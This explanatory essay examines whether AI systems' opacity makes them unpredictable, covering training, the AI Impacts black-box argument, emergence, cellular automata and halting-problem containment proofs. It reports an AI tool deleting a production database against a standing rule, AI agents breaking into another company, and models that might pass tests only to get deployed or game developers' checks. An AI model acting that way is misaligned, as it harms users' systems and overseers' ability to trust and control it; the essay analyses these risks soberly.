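# The "we don't know what they will do" argument: unpredictable behaviour in AI systems nobody fully understands

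## What does the "we don't know what they will do" argument claim?

The argument, which recurs in public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence, is that the companies building the most capable AI systems do not fully understand how those systems work, so nobody can say what the systems will do, and they are therefore dangerous. It applies mainly to large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and that people now use to answer questions, write software and operate other computers. Engineers call such a system a black box because its inputs and outputs are visible but nobody fully understands what happens in between.

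The argument got a good deal of media coverage in 2026. In *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning*, an August report for the American broadcaster NPR, Ruwitch described the experience of Jer Crane, who runs a Utah company that makes software for car-rental firms. Crane had asked an AI tool to find out why the test copy of his website didn't match the public one. The tool deleted the company's entire production database, despite a standing rule against destructive actions, and the repair took three days. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading figure in AI safety, then raised the question of what objectives such a system has after training. "The people who designed it really have no idea what it wants," he said. In *AI creators race to understand their creations*, a September column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,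 on increasingly capable AI: "no one fully understands the consequences of this." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told them that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they would with ordinary software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it."

Russell, Mallen and Altman each refer to a different unknown. Russell means the system's goals and Mallen means its construction. Altman's words appear in a column about machinery that its makers cannot read, but they concern what capable AI will do to the world, which could stay unclear even if the machinery were fully understood. The engineers who built the first cars understood the petrol engine but did not foresee the growth of suburbs. In Mint's *Future AI to have ‘superhuman’ capabilities*, Altman describes the industry as "sailing in unknown waters", but also warns against treating one alarming incident,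 a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, as proof of every feared outcome.

### How training produces a black box

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that has a tipping feature because a person added it. Language models are made differently.

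Developers start with a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. They set the weights at random, so at first the network produces gibberish. Then a training program repeats one small procedure an enormous number of times. It feeds the network a stretch of text, say "The capital of France is", and the network returns a probability for every possible next word. Suppose "Paris" gets 2%. The program converts that into an error score, the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. Had "Paris" got 90%, the score would have been about 0.1. Calculus gives the slope of the error for each weight, that is, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly, and the program shifts every weight a little way downhill:

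new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

The process then repeats with the next stretch of text. By the end, the network confidently predicts "Paris", although nobody has written a rule about France or a procedure for looking up capitals. Whatever the network does to reach that answer results from all those small adjustments.

A later phase, reinforcement learning, also adjusts the weights, but towards a different target. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program shifts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader typically has access to the model's output but not to the internal method that produced it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the field's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from the prediction phase, which he calls a "much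 simpler and less interpretable process".

Developers choose a network's layout and size, the text it trains on, the procedure that adjusts its weights and the standard of success. Amodei compares this to growing a plant: the gardener picks the species and places the trellis, but nobody decides the exact shape of the branches. The term "black box" is misleading in one respect, because developers can read every weight in their own models, but they lack an explanation of what billions of weights do together. Nothing in the training procedure proves that such an explanation is impossible, and a research field called interpretability tries to explain models' behaviour from their internal workings.

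### The argument in premises

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has published the most explicit statement of the argument. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set it out in four steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future):

1. Until now, people have mostly developed technology by understanding the mechanisms involved.
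2. Developers make current AI systems by taking random systems and modifying them again and again towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms that result.
3. A system whose mechanisms nobody understands is more likely to have unwanted consequences than a well-understood one.
4. If systems of this sort are powerful, the unwanted consequences may be catastrophic.

Step 2 is a fair description of training. Step 1 is meant to answer the objection that people have handled new technologies before. If they did so by understanding those technologies, their record is no reassurance about AI. Grace and colleagues doubt this step, because drug development seems to involve much trial and error with little understanding of mechanism. But the argument can survive without it. If drugs are a precedent, AI is less novel, and there is a record against which to check step 3. Step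 4 uses only the word "may", and Grace and colleagues concede that the four steps don't establish how large the risk is.

Few people have publicly endorsed the argument in this form. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* names people who have favourably discussed eight of its ten arguments, but it names nobody for this one, which it lists as "powerful black boxes". That is a little surprising, since a very similar argument was already in print.

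*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists opacity among the features that would make advanced AI systems harder to keep safe than other technologies. Engineers make bridges, planes and rockets reliable partly because they understand the physical principles involved and design each part accordingly, which lets them predict behaviour across a wide range of circumstances. Machine learning, in Carlsmith's description, searches among possible systems for one that does well on some external test. This gives engineers little direct control over what the system aims at, and systems with quite different aims could pass the same test. One system might behave well because it aims at good behaviour, and another because good behaviour gets it deployed. The two would score similarly on the test but could behave differently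 later.

Carlsmith is usually more cautious about this point than people who repeat it. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, and he leaves open the empirical question of how far the safety of past technologies rested on theory and how far on experiment. He also doubts that the main problem is not knowing how the systems work, because an agent that thinks much better than people do might remain hard to predict even if they understood its workings. In his main argument, opacity supports one of the six premises but is not itself a premise. The premise it supports is that building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that merely look good enough to use.

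### Three claims that share a slogan

"We don't know what it will do" can express at least three claims, and people can easily assert one but defend another.

The most sweeping reading of the slogan is that such a system might do anything. This anything-goes claim would be true only if understanding a system's mechanism were the only way to narrow down its behaviour, and it plainly isn't. People predict what their dogs will do without neuroscience, and a company that has trained ten language models can be very sure that the eleventh will write grammatical English. Even in the NPR report, Ruwitch describes Russell as unsurprised by the deleted database because, in Russell's view, AI systems pursue a goal literally and ruthlessly. Russell can expect that kind of failure without knowing which instruction will trigger it or what the system "wants", so his "no idea" is better read as "no reliable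 idea". A weaker claim, that nobody can rule out a disastrous act, is easier to defend but leaves open how probable the act is.

The third step of the AI Impacts argument makes a more modest claim, that poorly understood systems go wrong more often. Supporting this failure-rate claim would require counting the harms from technologies whose makers understood them and from technologies whose makers did not. New technologies tend to be poorly understood, but they also tend to be badly regulated, unfamiliar to their users and short of spare parts, so a raw count would attribute some harms to poor understanding that these other factors caused. For the result to apply to AI, AI would have to resemble the poorly understood technologies in whatever respect causes their failures. Even then, the result would only be a relative risk, and a system three times as likely to cause harm as a well understood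 one could still be very unlikely to do so.

Amodei's essay mostly argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful conduct, and so struggle to rule it out, because they cannot see what produces a model's behaviour. This is the assurance claim, that nobody can show a system is safe without understanding it. The claim holds only if testing alone cannot show safety, which Carlsmith's point about different systems passing the same test supports, and if no other safeguard, such as close monitoring or tight limits on what the system can access, is good enough to replace understanding. Concluding that the system should not be released also requires assuming that the builder must prove it safe, rather than the critic prove it dangerous.

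The assurance claim applies to harmless systems as well as dangerous ones, because neither can meet the demand for proof. Amodei gives an example from lending. Where the law requires an explanation for a mortgage decision, a lender cannot use a model that nobody can explain, even if it judges borrowers well. He also admits that opacity makes it hard to find definite evidence that the large-scale risks exist, which helps to explain why some people find the same theoretical arguments compelling and others find them laughable.

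People inside the companies now press this version hardest. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to common limits on their models and not cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Two days after his post, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported from more than two dozen sources that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources are anonymous and disagree about the remedy. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Such doubts are stronger evidence that assurance of safety is missing than of what the models would do if released.

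### How the argument fared in a poll

AI Impacts tested its arguments on the American public, and the black-box argument did badly. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with around 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. One of the eleven was a control. It was introduced like the rest as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

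In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The black-box argument was among the worst at raising estimates, along with the control and two others that the pollsters had also thought weak. An appeal to expert opinion came last. Yet the music argument was rated the third most "compelling", and every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5 on that scale. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

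AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. If the 500 participants were spread evenly over the eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one, and if two thirds of them did not change their estimates, an argument's rank depended on only 15 or 16 people. Wording also mattered. In the first round, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Readers found a paragraph about music nearly as persuasive as the real argument, so the poll is weak evidence about the argument's merits. It also tested only the four-step version, and therefore only the failure-rate claim. It did not ask participants whether a builder should have to show that a system is safe.

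### A mind, an ability, a pattern of conduct

People who say that something might "emerge" from AI systems mean that a whole system may develop properties or behaviour that its parts lack on their own. They differ widely on what they expect to emerge.

The most dramatic candidate is a mind. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, suggested in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that large computer networks "and their associated users" might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. He listed this as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence; the others were intelligent computers, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His main support was the steady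 improvement of hardware, which affects how powerful networks become but is hardly relevant to whether one could wake up. He offered no evidence that any network had begun to do so, and the enormous growth of the internet since 1993 has not provided any.

The argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on whether an individual model could be sentient, which Amodei counts among the questions that are hard to judge because models are opaque. Carlsmith defines the systems that worry him by what they can do, how they plan, and how accurately they model the effects of gaining and keeping power, and his definition does not include consciousness.

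The live dispute concerns abilities and conduct. An ability is something a system can do when called on, such as proving a theorem or breaking into a server, and the worry is that a new model may have abilities nobody planned or predicted. Conduct is what a system tends to do. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that evaluates models, gave NPR an odd example. His colleagues measured which pictures AI systems preferred, and images of happy children did well, as one might expect. They then had the systems generate the image that would satisfy this preference most, and got a square of coloured static. Hausenloy took this as a sign that nobody knows how the models work. A few sentences on the radio are weak evidence for that, but the test illustrates how a tendency that looks familiar on ordinary inputs can produce strange results on others.

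Either kind of surprise can occur without the other. A model may have an unforeseen ability and never use it to harm anyone. The tool that wiped Crane's database needed no new ability, since computers have long been able to delete files. Crane might have learned of the risk from a record of how such tools behave when they have access to a live system, but he would not have learned of it from forecasts of what the next model will be able to do.

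## Does emergent behaviour have to be unpredictable?

Philosophers and physicists have argued about the word "emergent" for about a century, and under most of their definitions an emergent property can be predictable. People who call an AI system's behaviour emergent, though, often mean that nobody could have predicted it.

### What the definitions imply

On the loosest definition, a whole is emergent if it has properties that its parts lack. The slogan for this idea, "More is different", is the title of a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that runs from physics to sociology, treats such novelty as the defining feature. For example, a lump of gold is shiny, although a single gold atom is not. A property can meet this definition whether or not it is predictable. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the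 example of a circle, whose individual points have no shape. Anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can work out the shape they make together.

In physics, most new states of matter, including superconductivity, surprised theorists who already knew the laws that the particles obey. Theorists did predict a few, such as topological insulators, which conduct electricity on their surface but not inside. According to McKenzie, all the successful predictions came from simplified models rather than from a full description of the atoms in a particular material.

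The British emergentists of the 1920s made a much stronger claim, that some truths about a whole can't be deduced from truths about its parts, even in principle. One of them, the philosopher C. D. Broad, held that special "trans-ordinal laws" connect the levels of nature. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls this kind of non-deducibility strong emergence. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red.

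Even strong emergence would leave room for prediction. Chalmers thinks it plausible that, as a matter of natural law, the same brain state always comes with the same conscious state. If so, somebody who had observed the connection once could predict it the next time, though they could not have predicted the first case from physics alone. Strong emergence has little bearing on what AI systems do, however. A language model's output follows from its weights, its input and the random numbers that help to select each word, so its behaviour could be strongly emergent only if the chips stopped following their program.

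That leaves weak emergence, which comes in two versions. For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, although someone could deduce it from them with enough work. In a note from his student days, which he appended to the paper, Chalmers writes that "Emergence is a psychological property", meaning that it depends on what a given observer finds interesting and how hard that observer finds the deduction. One of his examples, borrowed from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, is a shared computer that slows down badly when about 35 people are using it, although nobody wrote the number 35 into the operating system. The slowdown baffles a new user, while an administrator who has run the machine for a year plans around it. A phenomenon therefore becomes less emergent in this sense as the observer gains experience. When a model's behaviour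 surprises its developers, the surprise depends partly on what they knew, and somebody better informed may have expected the behaviour.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) wanted a definition of emergence that did not depend on the observer. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, in which each square on a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live one survives if two or three are. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five live squares, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find that out was to run it. He holds that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate the system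 to derive a weakly emergent state.

Bedau held that such states are still predictable, because somebody with the rules and the starting conditions can simulate the system and predict its behaviour with complete certainty. It is also possible to predict how often a behaviour will occur across many systems. For example, most random grids soon produce a glider, a five-square pattern that moves diagonally across the board. In general, nobody can tell in advance whether a particular grid will do so, but anyone can run a large number of them and count how many do. The measured frequency is a good guide to the next batch.

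### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram gave the best-known argument that complex systems are unpredictable by nature. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its exact outcome faster than running the process. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) contrasts this with the growth of a bacterial colony that starts from one cell and doubles every generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, or over a billion for generation 30, while doubling the total each generation takes only 30 steps. The formula 2ⁿ gives the answer without calculating the generations in between, so the colony's growth is reducible.

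Wolfram's main evidence comes from elementary cellular automata, which are about the simplest systems that can behave in a complicated way. Picture a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a result to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Here are three of them:

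| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name of a rule is its row of results read as a binary number: 10010010 is 146.

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by the patterns they produce. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, and class 2 rules make repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 patterns look random. In class 4, small structures travel across a regular background and collide in complicated ways. The sorting depends partly on judgement. Wolfram hypothesised that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

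The best case for it is rule 110, a class 4 rule. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is a universal computer, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that any machine can. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore work for every computer program. The halting problem, which the next section explains, rules out such a shortcut for questions about the unlimited future.

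A random appearance is much weaker evidence of unpredictability. Tabatabaei Ghomi lists rule 90 as an example of class 3. Under this rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. One can find a cell's colour after 1,024 steps without running those steps, by comparing the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right in the starting row. The cell will be black if exactly one of them is black, because the influences of all the cells in between cancel out in pairs.

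### Predicting the large pattern

Wolfram's argument assumes that a prediction has to get every cell right. Two physicists, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked what happens if one settles for less. Their method is a form of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and dropping the fine detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of N cells and gave each block a label, using fewer labels than there are possible blocks, so that some information was lost. Then they searched for a new rule that would carry the labels forward without any help from the cells underneath. The test was strict. For every possible starting row, two routes had to give the same result:

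run the old rule for N steps, then label the blocks = label the blocks, then run the new rule for one step

Rule 146 is a class 3 rule that produces a random-looking pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and labelled each block black if all three cells were black, and white otherwise. The labels follow rule 128, a class 1 rule with almost no complexity.

One can check this by hand. Under rule 146 a cell turns black only if it and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001. For three cells in a row to turn black, three of these trios must overlap, each sharing two cells with the next. The trio 100 can overlap with 001, which gives two black cells, but no third trio fits on either end. Only 11111 gives three. So three black cells in a row can come only from five, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. After three steps, a block of three cells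 is therefore entirely black only if it and the blocks on both sides were entirely black at the start, which is rule 128 applied to blocks instead of cells.

If each cell in the starting row is black or white with equal probability, one block in eight begins black. After three steps the share is one in 512, and after six it is one in 32,768. Under rule 146, large black patches predictably shrink from the edges and disappear, while single and paired black cells continue to form a jumble. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a longer follow-up, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small piece of the starting row. The effects on the jumble spread without limit, but the description in blocks stayed exactly the same. A system can therefore be extremely sensitive in its details and still be perfectly predictable in some larger respect.

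Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their variants with left and right or black and white exchanged. They did not know whether the obstacle was fundamental or whether they had run out of computing power, since the number of possible labellings grows very rapidly with block size, but in their follow-up they suspected computing power. Rule 154 belongs to the simple class 2, so failure doesn't correspond exactly to complexity.

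The count of 240 makes the result sound stronger than it is, because some of the successes simplify very little. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 labels. They also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step, but this works only because rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If one labels that sequence black and every other block of five cells white, all the labels are white after one step and stay white. The resulting forecast, that one particular pattern will never reappear, is always correct but almost worthless.

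Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that critics may call this example trivial, and they looked for a better one. They found it in a universal computer built by Albert and Culik, a cellular automaton whose cells have 14 possible states. Grouping the cells in pairs and giving each pair one of four labels produces a simple description that tracks three kinds of lasting structure. However, Albert and Culik left part of their rule table blank, and this result depends on filling the blanks with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged.

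Rule 184 is a clearer example of a useful coarse description. It models traffic on a single lane, where a black cell is a car that moves one place to the right whenever the space ahead is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair held no car, one car or two. These three labels follow a rule of their own, and they show where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed. That might be all a road planner needs, but it gives very little information about when a particular car will arrive.

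Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a large-scale description is partly subjective and partly dictated by the system. People can choose only among the descriptions that work for that system, and those may not answer the question they care about most. A software company might know very accurately how many mistakes its AI tool makes per thousand tasks and still have no idea whether tomorrow's mistake will be a misspelt heading or a deleted database.

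### How exact does a prediction have to be?

Tabatabaei Ghomi turns the same point into a general argument. Wolfram never defined irreducibility precisely, so Tabatabaei Ghomi examines what each possible meaning would rule out. If it means that a process is subject to the halting problem, then no single method can predict the outcome for every input, but different methods might still succeed for large groups of inputs. If it means that no other method's running time grows more slowly, that limit applies only in the very long run, and another method may well be faster over a short stretch. Other writers tie irreducibility to problems such as finding the shortest route through 100 towns. The exact answer is out of reach in practice, but computers find good routes quickly. On every reading, irreducibility rules out only prediction that has to work for all cases, over unlimited time or with perfect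 precision.

Science has never met such a standard, and it doesn't need to. Tabatabaei Ghomi points to weather forecasting, where researchers grade predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. For a choice between rain and no rain, it runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Suppose two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten. One who always claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, while one who always claims 90% scores 0.66. The first is no better at predicting which days will be wet, but judges more accurately how often the forecasts fail.

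This creates a dilemma for Bedau's definition. If only an exact and complete derivation counts, every physical system is weakly emergent, since nobody can predict any real system exactly. If an approximate derivation is enough, it may be possible to derive an irreducible system's behaviour without simulating it.

Defenders of the definition had already tried several ways to strengthen it. Tabatabaei Ghomi reports that Bedau specified in 2008 that he meant accurate and complete derivation, which leads to the first horn of the dilemma. Bedau also suggested that emergence comes in degrees. Paul Hovda tried to measure those degrees by the amount of computation a derivation needs, but acknowledged that the amount depends on the formal language and on how one counts the steps. Philippe Huneman added the condition that the system must show stable regularities at the larger scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi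 replies that irreducibility does not help explain those regularities, because coarse-graining removes it.

A defender could also save the definition by confining it to idealised models. The textbook pendulum has a formula that gives its position at any moment, and nobody has a similar formula for the R pentomino. That difference is real even though no actual pendulum follows the formula exactly. Tabatabaei Ghomi would say that the definition then explains nothing about the differences people observe in nature. His criticism weakens the inference from "irreducible" to "unpredictable" more than it weakens Bedau's 1997 paper, which allowed for both prediction by simulation and statistical laws.

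Still, Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument shows only that prediction isn't guaranteed to fail, not how to do it. It leaves open that a pinball genius might predict where the ball will go, but nobody has yet shown that ability. Approximation also helps much more with some questions than with others. A temperature forecast that is half a degree out is good, but a password guess that is one character out is useless. Similarly, approximation is more useful for estimating how often a type of AI agent issues destructive commands than for predicting whether one agent will issue a particular command on a particular afternoon.

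### Emergence as simplification

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, work in the tradition of complexity science. Citing Israeli and Goldenfeld, they say that emergence requires, at a minimum, a coarse-grained description that is shorter than the detailed one and still predicts what the system will do. Their standard example is a fluid. The equations of fluid dynamics need only a few bulk quantities, not the position and momentum of every molecule. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics for the same reason. Emergence in this sense makes prediction easier, so it is close to a contradiction to call a system "emergent and therefore unpredictable", as the popular view does.

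AI researchers mostly use the word "emergent" differently. Krakauer and colleagues found them applying it to sudden jumps in test scores as models grow, to abilities that nobody trained for, and to surprises generally. (A later section covers whether developers can forecast such abilities.) None of these shows that a simpler description has become available. A half-written program may do nothing until the programmer adds the last loop and then suddenly work, but nobody would say its behaviour had emerged.

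The stricter definition also has a drawback. It makes prediction part of the meaning of emergence, so one has to find a predictive description before calling a system emergent, and the label cannot be evidence that such a description exists. Krakauer and colleagues do not think anyone has conclusively found one for language models. They discuss OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to have formed an internal map of the board, which would be the kind of compact description they want. But another study found something more like a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used the map to choose its moves was weak.

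Another reason for caution in applying the results from cellular automata to AI is that coarse-graining worked so often there because one short rule generates everything. The rule for a two-colour automaton takes 8 bits to write down. The full table for blocks of four cells takes 16,384 bits, but all of them follow from those 8, so the table is full of regularities that make a simpler description possible. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore limited their conclusion to systems whose complexity is "the outcome of very simple rules". Krakauer and colleagues draw a related distinction between physical systems, in which many similar parts follow simple laws, and systems that learn, which absorb their structure from a complicated environment. A language model is a system that learns, and its environment is an enormous body of human writing.

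Systems shaped by learning can still have a simple large-scale description. Birds are products of evolution, and a few rules about spacing and alignment describe a flock well. Beliefs and desires similarly help us describe people. Krakauer and colleagues argue, though, that a language model's outward performance cannot show whether it has such a description, and that researchers have to look inside the network. The descriptions found there so far are not very compact. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who concluded that, even in fairly simple cases, only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. If that remains true, language models will be hard to predict because they lack emergence in this sense.

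## Has it been proved that advanced AI cannot be predicted?

Wolfram only conjectured that most complicated processes have no shortcut. But computer science has proofs that no general method can answer some questions about programs, and several writers have applied them to AI. The oldest is the mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will ever finish.

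### The halting problem

It is easy to tell whether some programs will finish, or halt. A program that adds up a column of figures stops at the end of the column, while one that counts upwards without a limit never stops. Other programs are much harder to judge. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, a question mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742. Running the program would give the answer if it halted, but if it were still running after a century, it might halt later or run forever.

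A halting checker would be a program that reads any program, together with its input, and always answers correctly whether it halts. Turing's proof that no such checker exists goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a halting checker.
2. Use it to write a new program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and asks the checker whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
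3. If the checker answers "it halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker answers "it runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.
4. Give Contrary its own text. Whatever the checker answers about Contrary, Contrary does the opposite, so the checker is wrong.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do, such as whether a program will ever print the letter X or harm anyone. Rice's theorem says that no method can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is less than 100 lines long, which is easy to check.

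### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) explicitly connects Turing's halting problem to AI. It supposes a function called Harm, which reads a program and its input and decides whether running the program would harm humans. The paper then takes any program T that only calculates, and so is harmless in itself, and adds a second stage that harms people once T has finished. The combined program harms people exactly when T halts. Harm could therefore be used to determine whether any such program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

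*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action. The paper defines containing such a system as blocking it when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. That requires Harm, an algorithm that decides whether a program would do harm. No such algorithm can exist, so perfect containment is impossible. The Max Planck Society headlined its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is much stronger than the text's claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

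The proof is sound, but it depends on requiring that every safe program be allowed to run. Without that requirement, containment is easy because a gatekeeper could refuse every program. A more useful gatekeeper would admit only the programs it had proved safe. Rice's theorem implies that it would sometimes refuse a safe program, but it need never admit a harmful one, provided its definition of harm was right. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions exist and expect them to have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but they do not mention that all the errors could be refusals of safe programs.

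Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk raised a different objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

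Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the "busy beaver", which is the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts, among very simple computers with a given number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. For five states, the best candidate, which two researchers found in 1989, halts after 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 rival machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and proved that the 1989 candidate was the winner. So an undecidable problem can have solvable cases, but this one took 35 years to settle, and any useful AI system is far more complicated than a five-state machine.

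CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since engineers could design it not to. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, and we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. This reply has weakened in practice, because AI agents now routinely write and run software. But the theorem still has little bearing on what an agent will do in a limited period, because the halting problem only arises when there is no time limit. We can determine whether a given program, with a given input, does something forbidden in its first million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps and watching.

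The programs that defeat checkers in these proofs are also unusual. Contrary runs the checker in order to do the opposite of what the checker predicts, which ordinary software doesn't do. An AI system that knew how its developers would examine it, and was trying to pass, would be a closer match. That would be a good reason to worry about such a system, but the worry would come from evidence about its aims and knowledge, not from Rice's theorem, which applies equally to spreadsheets.

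Journals still publish arguments that leap from the lack of a general prediction method to the claim that AI systems are unpredictable. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from Turing's theorem and from Gödel's, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. They conclude that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably and that perfect alignment with human values is unattainable, and they propose having differently minded AI agents restrain one another. Their experiment, ten ethical debates with 1,029 comments, measured how readily chatbots shifted their opinions under provocation. It cannot show whether anybody could have predicted those shifts.

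### Proof by construction

Developers could avoid the problem posed by arbitrary programs by building AI systems only in restricted ways. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) imagine a "judge" function that reads an AI system's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. They accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge. But a developer could start from a few components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This method could produce infinitely many systems, all of which would have the property.

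Their main example is halting. One pass through a neural network consists of a fixed number of simple operations, so it always ends, however many layers the network has. If the input is L bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs and show each output to the judge. This is impossible in practice, because even a 300-bit input, which is less than 40 characters of plain text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It takes far less computation to have the judge inspect each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless stock reply. The guarantee then depends on how reliable the judge is, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

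Agents create a further problem, because they work in loops. The model acts, receives the result and acts again, perhaps indefinitely, and a judge that approves each output on its own guarantees nothing about the whole series. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. They also suggest a utility function that penalises the system for running too long. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), gives a formula for it:

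U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds every possible reward. A counter would stop the system whatever its aims were. The cost function would stop it only if the system pursued U, and whether a system pursues the objective its designers specified is the problem Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

They also concede that a guarantee of halting doesn't make a system aligned. It makes alignment a question that a computer could settle in principle, though the computation might be too large to carry out. Strictly speaking, that is already true of every real computer. Its memory is finite, so a program that runs forever without outside input must eventually return to an earlier state, and a large enough checker could detect the repetition. But a single megabit of memory has 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Real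 systems are too large to check exhaustively, and undecidability has little to do with it.

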